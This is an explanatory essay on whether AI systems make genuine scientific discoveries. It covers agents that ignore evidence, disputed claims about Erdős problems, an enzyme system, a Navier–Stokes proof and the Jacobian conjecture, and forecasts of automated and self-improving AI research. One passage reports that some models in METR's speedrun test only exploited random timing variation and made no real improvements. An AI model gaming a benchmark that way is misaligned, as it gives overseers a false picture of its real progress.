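If a model's explanations add so little to its forecasts, perhaps its successes don't depend on its reasoning. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues, 2026) examines how models work through scientific tasks, as well as whether they finish them. The study includes more than 25,000 runs in eight domains, using GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-OSS-120B as agents, meaning that the models could use tools and act over many steps. Some tasks followed a settled procedure, such as setting up a molecular simulation. Others required the agent to find something hidden, such as which ions a solution contained.

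Claude Sonnet 4.5 then labelled each step in the agents' written records as, for example, forming a hypothesis, gathering evidence or changing a belief. In 68% of the records, an agent gathered evidence but did not use it. In 71%, the agent never updated a belief. Only 26% showed an agent changing its mind because evidence had refuted a hypothesis, and 7% showed an agent testing one hypothesis in several independent ways.

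In the same study, Ríos-García and colleagues gave the models separate questions on the knowledge and the reasoning that each domain requires. Reasoning ability was the best predictor of success on the tasks, accounting for 41.4% of the variation that their statistical model explained. The software around the AI model accounted for 1.5%. These results conflict with the paper's title, which suggests that results don't need reasoning.

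The two findings are compatible because a model could be good at deriving answers but careless about checking them. The questions test whether a model can derive an answer, which is what reasoning has meant so far. The labels record whether an agent tests its beliefs and gives up those that fail.

How much ignoring evidence matters depends on the task. Agents ignored evidence most often where a settled procedure existed, in 82% of records, yet some came close to perfect scores on the simpler tasks of this kind. A reliable procedure can work even when the agent doesn't check the results along the way. On tasks with something hidden to find, agents ignored evidence in 60% of records, but even the best scored below 60% on the hardest versions of chemical analysis and of working out a molecule's structure. Showing agents the first steps of a successful attempt didn't help with those tasks, and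 they improved only when they saw almost the entire solution.

There are reasons to treat the percentages with some caution. Claude Sonnet 4.5 labelled the records and was also one of the models under test. An agent might have used evidence without mentioning it in the written record. It is also hard to judge how bad 68% is without the same measurement for human scientists. All three models are well behind those of late 2026, and the researchers already knew the answer to every task.

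The study shows that success on known tasks doesn't guarantee scientific reasoning, but it doesn't settle whether discovery needs such reasoning. How an agent reasons matters most when nobody can check its answer. A proof that passes a proof checker is valid even if the agent ignored half its evidence, but when the same agent reports that a drug is safe, people have to judge the claim mostly by how the agent handled the evidence. Jimenez and colleagues make the related point that philosophers could treat discovery and understanding as one practice while only humans did science, but that machines may now separate the two.

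Earlier studies of this kind, on weaker models, also reached pessimistic conclusions. *Generative AI lacks the human creativity to achieve scientific discovery from scratch* (2025) had a model act as a scientist in a simulated molecular genetics laboratory. The model made incremental discoveries but no fundamental ones, failed to notice anomalies in its results, and was overconfident that it had succeeded. The study is now mainly of historical interest as a measure of ability, though missing anomalies seems much the same fault as ignoring evidence.

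### Why recall, ideas and forecasts come apart

These experiments are strong evidence against premise 1, that models succeed mostly through recorded knowledge, if the premise means that models recite recorded answers. GPT-6 found hidden laws that nobody had recorded, including many built on formulas it couldn't recite, and it far outperformed a model with an equally good memory. The premise is still plausible if it means only that models use recorded methods. The models in AInstein struggled when a solution had to come from another field, and agents did best where somebody had already worked out the procedure.

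A model can be good at recall, at generating ideas or at forecasting without being good at the other two, because each depends on different information. To recall an answer, a model needs only to have stored it, and to have a good idea, it needs to find just one approach that would work. To forecast, it has to know which approaches scientists will try and which will succeed, and this depends on facts nobody has observed yet and decisions nobody has made.

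Suppose a problem has five workable solutions and scientists publish one of them. A model that picks one of the five at random will always have a workable idea but will match the published one only 20% of the time, which is close to AInstein's match rate. Making the model's ideas more detailed or inventive wouldn't help it match, and CUSP provides a real example. Between GPT-4o and GPT-5.4, the proposals' average score rose from 2.9 to 6.2 out of 10 for specificity and from 2.4 to 4.9 for novelty, but only from 2.2 to 3.3 for fit with the real advance.

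Poor forecasts are weak evidence that models can't make discoveries. Scientists run experiments because they often can't predict which of their ideas will work. A model with a quick verifier can likewise try all five solutions without forecasting anything. Forecasting matters when tests are slow and somebody has to choose which ideas to test.

Even when models have data, they often fail to pick the best formula they have produced. Huang and colleagues had GPT-5.4-mini make 20 attempts at each of the 118 real problems and pick the best of its formulas. Going from five attempts to 20 would have raised its average score for fit by 4.5 points if it had always picked the best one, but its actual choices raised it by less than 2. In 60% of its choices among five formulas, it passed over one that was at least as good on both fit and scientific validity and better on one of them. On a subset of 66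 problems, the best formula that GPT-5.4-mini tried within a single attempt scored on average 0.14 higher than the one it submitted. The difference was only 0.03 to 0.04 for the strongest models, GPT-6 and Opus 5.5.

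## Tracing disputed AI discoveries to their sources

In a controlled experiment, researchers choose the problem and know what would count as recall. When a company announces a discovery without such a control, people have to trace the result back to its sources. Four claims made between October 2025 and September 2026 show how much this tracing can establish.

### Three questions and a search

Arguments about AI discoveries tend to mix up three questions: whether the result was new to the world, whether it was new to the model or had already appeared in its training data, a search or a prompt, and what grade of novelty it had. The answers can differ. For example, a model might independently derive a theorem that an obscure journal published in 1970, or repeat an unpublished theorem from someone's private draft.

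*LLMs, Reasoning and Plagiarism* offers a near-duplicate test for hidden retrieval. Applied to a claimed discovery, it works roughly like this:

1. Write down the result and its main steps without the model's wording.
2. Search everything the model could have seen for a passage that contains them, or that would contain them after trivial changes, such as different symbols or numbers.
3. If there is such a passage, assume retrieval unless somebody can show otherwise. If a thorough search finds none, copying is no longer a good explanation.

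Tracing a disputed discovery means looking for an earlier source that contains the whole solution. Swanson's hypothesis about fish oil would pass as new even though both halves were already in print, because no article had joined them.

A single match is strong evidence of retrieval, but the value of a failed search depends on how complete the searched collection is. The test is therefore easy to apply when the possible source is a published paper and very hard when it is a private draft.

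### Erdős problems with published solutions

The mathematician Paul Erdős left hundreds of unsolved problems, and Thomas Bloom runs a website that tracks them. In October 2025, Kevin Weil, who led OpenAI's science team, posted that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved Erdős problems and made progress on 11 others. Bloom called this a dramatic misrepresentation. "Open" on his site meant only that he didn't know of a paper with a solution, and GPT-5 had found such papers. Weil deleted the post.

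The solutions weren't new to the world, so they have no grade of novelty. GPT-5 didn't have to derive anything, because it had openly searched the literature and returned references. The announcement mistakenly presented these papers as discoveries. Days earlier, Weil's colleague Sébastien Bubeck had correctly described one of the finds as a problem on Bloom's list that somebody had solved 20 years before.

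Finding the papers was still useful, because the person who kept the list had missed them. But the episode shows that a problem being listed as open is weak evidence that nobody has solved it. An overlooked solution is less likely for a famous conjecture, such as the one in discrete geometry that an OpenAI model disproved in May 2026, because many specialists would have noticed an earlier one.

### Anthropic's enzyme system

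Biologists first noticed CRISPR, the basis of modern gene editing, as an odd repeating sequence in bacterial DNA. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* presented an early result from a new laboratory the company set up to see whether AI could make such discoveries systematically.

Anthropic's scientists gave Claude agents five examples of reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA, and asked them to look for more in databases of DNA from soil, seawater and other habitats. About 950 agents worked for 21 hours, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model*. They found more than 200,000 genes for this type of enzyme and picked out 20 for a closer look. One agent noticed that some viruses that infect bacteria have a string of short repeats next to two genes, one for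 a reverse transcriptase and one for an unknown protein. Anthropic named this system ART.

The Indian Express' *Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system* reports that Anthropic acknowledged earlier studies had identified the enzyme. The company said Claude appeared to be the first to recognize the array of repeats and the extra protein.

Days later, Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, disputed even this. According to *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), a New York Times report reprinted in the Irish Times, Mestre came across the enzymes in 2022, and he and his colleagues found the array and the protein more than a year before Anthropic's announcement. They hadn't published, but other specialists knew about the work. Seth Shipman, a bioengineer in San Francisco, said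 he had been discussing it with Mestre for years.

Whether the array was new to the world depends on what counts as known. It was apparently missing from the public record, and Swanson and Smalheiser claimed no more than that for their hypotheses. But it doesn't meet Boden's standard, which is that an idea must be new in history.

It is harder to say whether the array was new to Claude. Mestre had used Anthropic's models for about three years and had shown Claude drafts of his dissertation and of a manuscript about these systems. Anthropic replied that it had not trained Claude on any user transcripts and that its biologists could not see them. Mestre said he couldn't be sure that Anthropic had relied on his work, but he gave two reasons to suspect it. The systems are rare and their RNA genes are hard to tell from random sequence, yet the agents found them very quickly. The agents also supported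 the finding with data from the same 2022 experiment his team had used, which recorded the viral RNA in an infected microbe.

Neither reason is strong. The search took only 21 hours, but it used 950 agents, which makes about 20,000 agent-hours, or ten years of work for one person at 2,000 hours a year. The 2022 data were also an obvious place to check whether such a virus makes the RNA in question. Mestre granted that coincidences happen, since people in the field do much the same things. Dario Amodei said that a team at Stanford had independently described a comparable but distinct system, which suggests that the field was ready for such a discovery. Repeat runs of Anthropic's search missed the array. That fits a lucky search better than an answer the model had firmly memorized, though a faintly memorized answer might also surface only occasionally.

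Even if Anthropic's denial is accurate, Claude could have had help from other sources. A company that Mestre had advised filed a patent application in 2023 on reverse transcriptases, including the ones he had found, and such applications normally become public after 18 months. Exposure to the application might have made Claude more likely to examine those enzymes, although Mestre's account suggests that his team found the array only later. The scientists' instructions could also have helped, but Anthropic did not publish the exact prompts.

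The finding belongs to the lowest grade of novelty, a new result by known methods. Geneticists have long looked at what lies beside known genes, and the agents applied this technique to a great deal of data. Nobody yet knows what the system does, and other scientists haven't reviewed the preprint. Feng Zhang, one of the pioneers of CRISPR, called the repeats "genuinely intriguing" in remarks that Anthropic released.

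### OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. For about 90 years, mathematicians did not know whether a smooth flow in three dimensions could "blow up", meaning that its speed would grow without limit in a finite time. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for a proof of any one of four statements. In statements A and B, the flow always stays smooth when no outside force acts on it. In statements C and D, it can blow up when a smooth force acts on it.

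OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), published on 8 September, announced a proof of C and D by an unreleased model. The company gave the four versions of the problem to separate groups of agents, which could run code and read a stored copy of the internet. It also gave them easier problems, including blow-up for the Euler equations, which are the Navier–Stokes equations without viscosity. In about 50 hours, nearly 100 agents solved a version of the Euler problem with no outside force. OpenAI then moved agents over from other problems, put the Euler solution in their prompts and passed useful ideas between groups. The group that succeeded had around 10,000 agents, and the proof came about 88 hours after the first agents started.

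GPT-6 Astra then spent 17 hours putting the result into Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. This is strong evidence that the theorem is true, but weaker evidence that the paper is correct. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) compared the paper with the Lean version and found that they don't match.

A small example shows the problem. The polynomial x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. Astra was asked to translate a wrong proof of this into Lean. The wrong proof factored the polynomial as (x − 1)(x + 1)², but Astra returned a valid proof that used the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1). Lean accepted Astra's proof, but the original argument was still wrong.

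In OpenAI's paper, one lemma bounds the first m derivatives of a function using m + 4 derivatives of another. The closest statement in the Lean code uses m + 5, which makes it a weaker claim, and its proof is slightly different. The paper and the code also state and prove a bound on the fluid's pressure differently. Bastounis and colleagues take no position on whether the written proof is correct, but say it needs the same peer review as any other proof.

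Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Hansen thinks the Lean code does contain a solution to the problem. OpenAI answered that its models may have come up with two distinct proofs. If so, anyone tracing the ideas to their source would need to trace both proofs.

Official acceptance will take time because the Clay Institute requires publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians (Popular AI, 2026, *OpenAI says AI solved a $1 million math problem*). OpenAI says it won't claim the prize.

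The dispute over sources concerns two mathematicians, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. They had collaborated privately for nearly a year on closely related problems, using both Claude and OpenAI's Codex. The dates below come from OpenAI and from Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI's breakthrough solution for the elusive Navier-Stokes problem overshadowed by plagiarism controversy*, which draws on a statement by Buckmaster.

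| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 15 August | Buckmaster and Alpöge obtain blow-up with a smooth force for the Euler equations and a related system |
| 22 August | They verify the result in Lean |
| 28 August | OpenAI starts to train its new model |
| 1 September | OpenAI hears a rumour that two Millennium problems have fallen, and launches its agents |
| 5 September | The agents reach the Navier–Stokes proof |
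| 6 September | OpenAI and Buckmaster discuss their results |
| 8 September | Both sides publish |

Buckmaster asked OpenAI whether the model had trained on the pair's Codex sessions, which held all their drafts. OpenAI replied that the model did not look up user data, according to his account, quoted in Willison's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026). When he asked again about training, he got no answer. He has since said he is making no accusation, according to The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026).

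OpenAI replied publicly that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before publication, and that nobody accessed specific user data to solve the problem. It considers it unlikely that its models benefited from what the pair typed into its products, but "cannot rule out" that they did, through data stripped of personal identifiers. The Indian Express' *Navier-Stokes problem* points out that removing a person's identity from data does not necessarily remove the ideas. It adds that another mathematician, Andreas Thom, had asked whether his private ChatGPT conversations informed an earlier OpenAI result. An OpenAI researcher told him they hadn't, but Thom said the answer left open whether the company had trained on those conversations.

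Even if the model had trained on every draft, it would have gained less than the whole proof. According to OpenAI, the pair had solved the Euler problem with a force. The Euler problem leaves out viscosity, which tends to smooth a real fluid's motion. OpenAI's agents solved Euler without a force and Navier–Stokes with one. The pair did not report having either result in August.

The drafts could still have supplied a strategy. Buckmaster says that he and Alpöge had quietly made exactly the same decision, to look for blow-up with a force, and that he knew of nobody else working on it. But this was one of four options the Clay Institute had published, and OpenAI says it tried them all. Both teams also drew on published work by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, so some resemblance between the proofs is expected. Stronger evidence would be an unusual technical step that appears in the pair's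 drafts and in OpenAI's proof but nowhere in the literature. OpenAI says the proofs differ significantly. Mathematicians can now check this for the published versions, but not for the drafts.

The rumour also gave OpenAI an idea of where to use its computing power, even though the rumour was wrong and the pair did not have a solution of Navier–Stokes at the time. Willison wonders whether merely hearing that an unpublished solution exists is now enough to make a company spend millions of dollars on finding it first. Such a rumour wouldn't count as retrieval, because it contains no mathematics.

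The proof appears to be new to the world. It was probably also largely new to the model, although outsiders can't tell how much the drafts helped. Its grade of novelty is less certain, because mathematicians are still working through the argument. If it mostly extends Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's approach, it is a new result by known methods, however difficult and important. It could instead be a new combination, but nobody has yet shown that it contains a new concept.

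On 20 November, Buckmaster and Alpöge posted a 79-page paper that may go further than OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes equations. It claims blow-up with no outside force, which is closer to what most people imagine the problem to be. When Hindustan Times published *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems*, nobody outside the team had reported confirming that the Lean version matches the real problem, and the pair hadn't yet released a numerical certificate that the proof depends on.

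### The counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture

The Jacobian conjecture, which Ott-Heinrich Keller posed in 1939, concerns maps built from polynomials. A simple one takes a point (x, y) to

(u, v) = (x + y², y)

The Jacobian determinant measures how much a map stretches or shrinks a small region. Here it is 1 × 1 − 2y × 0 = 1 everywhere. The map also has a polynomial inverse, since x = u − v² and y = v. The conjecture was that every polynomial map has a polynomial inverse if its determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere. In one variable this is obvious, because a polynomial with a constant slope is a straight line. In more variables, mathematicians failed for decades to prove it and produced many incorrect proofs.

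In 2026 a counterexample disproved the conjecture. Accounts of who found it differ in emphasis. Smithsonian Magazine writes that Alpöge used one of Anthropic's models to disprove the conjecture, while New Scientist, as quoted in The Week's *The controversy over OpenAI's maths miracle*, credits Claude Fable 5 with finding the counterexample.

A counterexample is much easier to check than a 166-page proof. A reader only has to confirm that the determinant is constant and that the map sends two different points to the same point, which means it has no inverse. A known theorem guarantees that every counterexample over the complex numbers has such a pair of points.

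This also makes hidden retrieval unlikely. The solutions to some Erdős problems sat unnoticed because few people were looking for them. But anyone who had written down a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture could have verified it with a short calculation and become famous, so an overlooked copy in the training data is very unlikely. A private draft is possible, but its author would have had good reason to complain by now.

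Much of the relevant mathematics was already known. Mathematicians had shown that the conjecture holds for polynomials of degree two, and in two variables for degrees up to 100, so anyone searching for a counterexample could rule out those cases. They had also shown that if the conjecture fails at all, it fails for some map of degree three, though that map may need many variables. None of this earlier work contains a counterexample, so the counterexample was new to the world.

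The counterexample uses only the field's existing terms, so it is not a new concept. It is at least a new result by known methods. It may also be a new combination, but that depends on how Alpöge and Claude found it, which the counterexample itself does not show.

Alpöge could also have supplied important ideas in his prompts. His account of a later project, a claimed proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he also posted on 20 November, describes one way he and Claude divided the work. He chose the approach and steered Claude towards a simpler version of the problem that he already understood. Claude then "far outpaced me", he wrote, and supplied key steps that he admits he does not yet fully understand. A search for near-duplicates in the training data would miss guidance like Alpöge's, because the model received it only in conversation.

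### Why outsiders cannot settle what was new to a model

To test whether a result was new to a model, an outsider would need a full list of its training data, which AI companies don't publish. User conversations are the material that matters most in the disputed cases, and outsiders are least likely to see them because a company can't release them without exposing its customers' private work.

Access to the training data would help, but it might not be enough. A search for matching text can find copied passages but misses the same idea in different notation. A match also doesn't prove that the passage made any difference, since the model might have reached the result without it. The cleanest test would be to train a second model on the same data without the drafts and see whether it still succeeds. For a leading model this would be very expensive, and only the company could do it. A single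 success or failure would also be weak evidence, because long searches depend partly on luck.

An easier test is to run an older version of the model, from before the researchers uploaded their drafts. If it finds the result, the drafts weren't necessary, but a failure is inconclusive because the older model may be weaker. Mestre had shared his work with Claude over about three years, so testing his case might require a very old version.

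The companies' statements therefore matter a lot, and they differ in strength. Anthropic flatly denies that it trained Claude on user transcripts, and an auditor with access could disprove that claim if it were false. OpenAI's denial covers what its researchers and agents looked at, but not what the model learned in training. Popular AI notes that OpenAI may train on personal ChatGPT and Codex content unless the user opts out, but by default excludes content from business products and the API, the interface for other companies' software. Researchers can therefore reduce the risk to future work by using a business product or the API instead of a personal account.

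Outsiders can still put some limits on how much leaks could explain. Suppose each of ten AI discoveries has a 30% chance (an invented figure) of having come from somebody's private work. If the cases are independent, the chance that all ten did is 0.3^10, or about six in a million. They may not be independent, because one company's training practices could affect all ten. If either all ten leaked or none did, the chance would be 30%. But each leak also requires someone who had already solved the problem and told a model about it. That is believable for an enzyme system that several laboratories knew about, and becomes less believable as the number of solved problems grows and nobody comes forward with an earlier solution.

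### What depends on the answer

RAND's 2025 commentary predicted that people would argue for years about whether language models can make discoveries, partly because they don't agree on what counts as one. The four cases support this. The table applies four criteria that people might reasonably choose.

| Criterion | Erdős problems | Enzyme array | Navier–Stokes | Jacobian conjecture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
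| Absent from the published record | No | Apparently | Yes | Yes |
| Nobody had found it privately | No | No | As far as anyone knows | As far as anyone knows |
| Outsiders can rule out help from private data | Irrelevant | No | No | No, but a leak is unlikely |
| A new concept | No | No | Not shown | No |

Someone who uses the first criterion counts three discoveries, while someone who requires a new concept counts none. They could agree on every fact and still disagree about whether AI makes discoveries, and more evidence about the training data would not settle that part of the disagreement.

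For forecasters, the most important uncertainty is often whether the result was new to the model. If scientists privately work out 100 results a year and models only pick these up and announce them early, the world still gets 100 results a year, but a few months sooner. If models instead derive results that nobody has worked out, the total can grow with the computing power companies use for the search. Forecasts that research automation will speed up science, and forecasts that a model could design a weapon with no precedent, assume something like the second case.

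Other forecasts, such as those about novices and documented weapons, barely depend on it because retrieval can be enough. A model that finds forgotten papers has discovered nothing new, but it still saves researchers time, as GPT-5 did for Bloom.

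## How views on novelty change forecasts of automated research

Automating research could mean that AI does the routine work while people have the ideas, or that AI does everything. Forecasts that start from these different assumptions reach very different conclusions about the speed of research. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) sorts most existing models into two families, one in which AI multiplies the effort of human researchers and one in which it replaces them. The paper adds a model in which AI finds only the results within its reach. Tom Cunningham, the economist who separated knowledge-sharing from knowledge-creating models, and Manish Shetty both work at METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do. They focus on research on AI itself, where faster research produces better AI, which may speed up research again.

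### AI multiplies human effort

In the multiplier model, people still do the research, but AI lets them do more of it. If AI doubles a team's speed, every project takes half the time it otherwise would, for as long as the team keeps using the AI.

In these forecasts, AI usually speeds up research by taking over some of a researcher's tasks. Suppose coding takes four-fifths of a researcher's time and AI makes it instantaneous. The remaining fifth takes as long as before, so the researcher works five times as fast, and no further improvement in coding can increase that speed.

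Thomas Kwa (2026), also of METR, tried to estimate such a multiplier from Anthropic's report that its staff were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Assuming that the new code was as good and as concise as the old, he found a more than twofold increase in a researcher's total output under every model he tried. Other people at METR disagree with him, and no one else has checked the mathematics.

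This model requires the fewest assumptions about novelty. A system that could only recall known methods would still save time for researchers, who would supply the new ideas. Someone who believes that AI merely recites what people have written can therefore forecast much faster research without contradiction. Reasoning would let AI take over more tasks and raise the multiplier, but the calculation doesn't depend on AI discovering anything.

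### AI replaces researchers

In the replacement model, AI does the whole job. Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* describes the version that Tom Davidson studies at the research organisation Forethought. Davidson thinks fewer than a hundred top researchers may be driving the biggest innovations in AI. If an AI system could match one of them, a company could run thousands or millions of copies.

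Better software would then let the same chips run more copies. Whether this loop speeds up or dies out depends on the returns to research, r. Ho and Whitfill's *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025) defines r so that doubling the research input multiplies the output by 2^r. If r is 1.2, twice as much research makes the software 2.3 times as efficient. The same chips can then run 2.3 times as many AI researchers, who improve efficiency by a further factor of 2.7. If r is 0.8, the first gain is a factor of 1.74, the second is 1.56, and later gains keep shrinking.

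Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, add an economic loop, in which higher output pays for more research. They simulated an economy with fully automated software research and 5% automation in other sectors. Within six years it reached a singularity, meaning growth that heads to infinity in finite time. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) argues that a singularity is harder to reach than such models suggest, and that growth can be faster than exponential without one. It also stresses how long each cycle of the loop takes, since even a loop with strong returns is slow if each new generation takes a year to build.

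Novelty matters to this model mainly through the assumption that AI can replace a researcher at all. It has little effect on r, which depends on how quickly improvements get harder to find. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* describes a system that handles the entire cycle of AI development, from formulating research questions to refining the finished product. If that cycle sometimes needs a new concept, a system that can't produce one hasn't replaced the researchers. A forecaster who doubts that AI can form new concepts should therefore question the model's starting assumption, whatever the value of r.

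### AI takes the results within its reach

Cunningham and Shetty think neither family describes 2026 well, because AI agents were already advancing some research on their own but could not replace researchers. They compare an unsolved research problem to an apple tree, where the apples are undiscovered improvements. A person and a robot pick the apples. The robot is cheap and fast, but it can't reach the high branches.

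The share of apples still on the tree is

remaining = λe^(−r_H x_H − r_A x_A) + (1 − λ)e^(−r_H x_H)

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| λ | Share of all improvements that agents can reach | 0.6 |
| x_H | Spending on people | Varies |
| x_A | Spending on agents | Varies |
| r_H | Rate at which spending on people finds improvements | 1 |
| r_A | Rate at which spending on agents finds the improvements within their reach | 4 |
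| e | The mathematical constant, about 2.718 | 2.718 |

The equation's first term covers the low apples, which both people and agents can pick, and the second covers the high apples, which only people can pick. The exponentials mean that each unit of spending yields the same fraction of the remaining apples, and so fewer apples than the unit before.

With the values in the example, which are only illustrative, a budget should go to agents first. At the start, a small amount spent on agents finds 2.4 times as much as the same amount spent on people (0.6 × 4 against 1). The agents soon run short of low apples, however, and their return falls to match that of people when

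x_A = (1 / r_A) × ln[λ(r_A − r_H) / ((1 − λ)r_H)] = ¼ × ln 4.5 ≈ 0.376

All further money should go to people, however large the budget. The table compares the result with spending on people alone and with a world where AI doubles what people can do, as in the multiplier model. Each figure is the share of improvements still undiscovered.

| Total budget | People alone | Agents first, then people | People with doubled effort |
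|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.368 | 0.286 | 0.135 |
| 3 | 0.050 | 0.039 | 0.0025 |

With a budget of either 1 or 3, agents cut the undiscovered share by about 22%, as much as an extra 0.25 units of money for people would. This gain happens once, and people then make progress at the same proportional rate as before. Doubling human effort is equivalent to an extra 1 unit at the smaller budget and an extra 3 at the larger one, so its advantage over agents grows with the budget.

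The same equation explains why a company can't repeat an agent's success by running it again. In the example, spending 0.376 on agents removes 47% of the apples from a full tree, but spending the same amount again removes only another 10% because few low apples are left. As Cunningham and Shetty put it, one agent can be as good as one person even though two agents are not as good as two people.

A more capable model raises λ and produces another jump. The mathematician Terence Tao describes a similar pattern in the Erdős problems. He says AI systems have solved the easiest ones and may solve a few more after the next big advance in the models. Total progress could still look smooth, because companies release models often and people also use them as assistants.

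The model represents an opinion about novelty as a number, λ. If agents could only repeat answers already recorded for the problem, λ would be 0 and they would contribute nothing on their own. If λ were 1, they could find everything that people can, and the equation would describe full replacement. Cunningham and Shetty assume a value in between, so agents can derive unrecorded results, but not all that people can.

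### What puts an improvement out of reach

Cunningham and Shetty call an improvement a low apple if an agent can find it, whatever the reason. They don't equate low apples with new results by known methods, or high apples with new combinations and new concepts.

Their best evidence comes from the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. In 77 records since May 2024, contestants cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.4. One human contribution, a new method of adjusting a model's weights called Muon, reduced the time by 21%. Another applied a pattern from computer vision to language models, a new combination that gave an 8% speed-up. Contributions from AI systems looked shallow in comparison. One replaced slow loops with calls to a faster library, for a speed-up of about 1.2%, and another merged two operations on the graphics chip, for about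 0.9%.

These examples fit the tempting view, but others from the same contest don't. People gained 32% by combining known techniques and 30% by importing existing software, both more than Muon achieved. Improvements in this contest evidently didn't have to be novel to be valuable, so an agent limited to recorded methods could in principle have found some of the largest ones.

The cost of testing may matter more than novelty. Cunningham and Shetty expect agents to struggle with pre-training, where testing a change at full scale is expensive, and to do better at finding good prompts, where they can try many ideas cheaply. Agents can therefore fail to make an improvement even when it is easy to think of.

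Estimates of how much work agents can do are rough. Cunningham and Shetty give two figures as of March 2026: about a week of professional work in one passage and around a month in another. They describe the larger figure as a very loose reading of the evidence.

In July, METR (2026) tried to measure reach more directly with an "expenditure horizon", the budget at which an agent and a person make equal progress. From interviews with two prolific contributors to the speedrun, METR estimated that each 1% improvement took a person around 16 hours, or about $2,400 of labour at $150 an hour. When METR ran agents on the same problem, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 only exploited random variation in the timings, while GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 made real improvements. The models' horizons ranged from $0 to about $3,000.

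At $150 an hour, $3,000 buys 20 hours of a person's time, which is less than a week's work. But experiments accounted for 70–90% of the cost of most runs. METR thinks its set-up was inefficient, although it doubts that cheaper experiments would have changed the horizons dramatically. Companies have also since released stronger models. The method covers only agents working alone, and people working with agents might do much better.

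### When reach sustains itself

If the tree is AI research, picking apples can make the robot taller. Cunningham and Shetty assume that each generation of agents picks everything within its reach, and that the next generation's reach rises in proportion to the total harvest once the harvest has passed a minimum. Without further human work, progress sustains itself if

f(λ)β > 1

Here f(λ) is the density of apples at the agents' current reach, and β is how much each additional unit of apples extends the next generation's reach.

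Suppose f is 1 and something raises the agents' reach by 0.01. If β is 0.8, the extra apples raise the next generation's reach by 0.008 and the following one's by 0.0064, and the total gain approaches 0.05. If β is 1.2, the successive gains are 0.012 and 0.0144, and they keep growing while the density lasts. For gains to grow like this in METR's time horizon, which measures the length of the tasks that AI can complete, each doubling has to bring more than one doubling in the next generation.

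Agents might therefore climb a long way without new concepts if enough ordinary improvements lie just above their reach. New concepts matter if the tree has a gap, a height at which every remaining improvement depends on an idea the agents can't have. The density there is close to zero, so the agents stall until a person supplies the idea or finds enough other improvements to carry them past the gap. Forecasters need to know the density of undiscovered improvements, but nobody has measured it, so they can't use this condition to predict a date.

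*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) derives a similar condition, in which a "reproduction number" has to exceed 1, much as it does for an epidemic to grow. It adds that self-amplification can begin before anyone sees progress accelerate, and that progress can be rapid without being self-amplifying. A forecaster therefore can't tell from the current speed of progress whether the condition is met.

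Cunningham and Shetty call their self-improvement model a proof of concept, and it simplifies research in several ways. Its agents search at random, whereas real researchers focus on promising areas. It leaves out the scarce computing power needed to run experiments. It also assumes that human discoveries don't create new opportunities for agents, although in practice Muon, for instance, gave later contestants a new method to refine.

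The apple-picking model's most serious omission may be the help that agents give people. In November 2026, METR reported on 11 weeks of research inside Anthropic. The blogger Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes its conclusion that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before October 2025, probably mostly because of AI. Staff told METR that AI helped mainly by assisting them, and less through fully autonomous work. The multiplier model covers such assistance, but a forecast based only on apple-picking would have missed most of the effect.

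### Forecasts based on longer tasks

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gives a 60% chance that an AI system will be able to build its own successor without human involvement by the end of 2028. His argument in *Import AI 455* (Clark, 2026) relies heavily on the length of the tasks that AI can do, which he says grew from about 30 seconds in 2022 to about 12 hours in 2026. He also says that much of an AI researcher's work breaks down into tasks of a few hours. The argument requires AI to complete ordinary tasks dependably and combine the results, but it doesn't require new concepts unless building a successor turns out to need one.

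Anthropic's Dario Amodei's 2023 answer to Patel was about novelty, but his position in 2026 depends on it much less. Chan and Huamani, in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown*, quote his September essay, which urged companies to "slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models" so that safety measures could catch up. Capabilities could advance faster than safety measures under any of the three models, including the one in which people have all the ideas. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes a statement by another Anthropic co-founder, Sam McCandlish, who said METR had concluded that AI couldn't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. METR still thought that progress could accelerate further.

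AI Futures is the forecasting group of Daniel Kokotajlo, who argued with Patel about the lack of AI discoveries. According to Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress*, the group's *AI 2027* scenario assumes that very strong coding agents will develop into research agents that understand experiments better. The group also models "research taste" in people and AI, which is roughly the ability to choose promising experiments. This ability is valuable even when every available idea is a recombination of old ones.

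AI Futures' forecast therefore depends more on judgement and experiments than on new concepts. Cunningham and Shetty object that the group's model summarizes all progress in one number, software efficiency. Two programs can be equally efficient even though agents have already found all the easy improvements to one and none to the other. Further work by agents would help the second program far more, but a single number can't show that difference.

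### Naam's doubts about reliability

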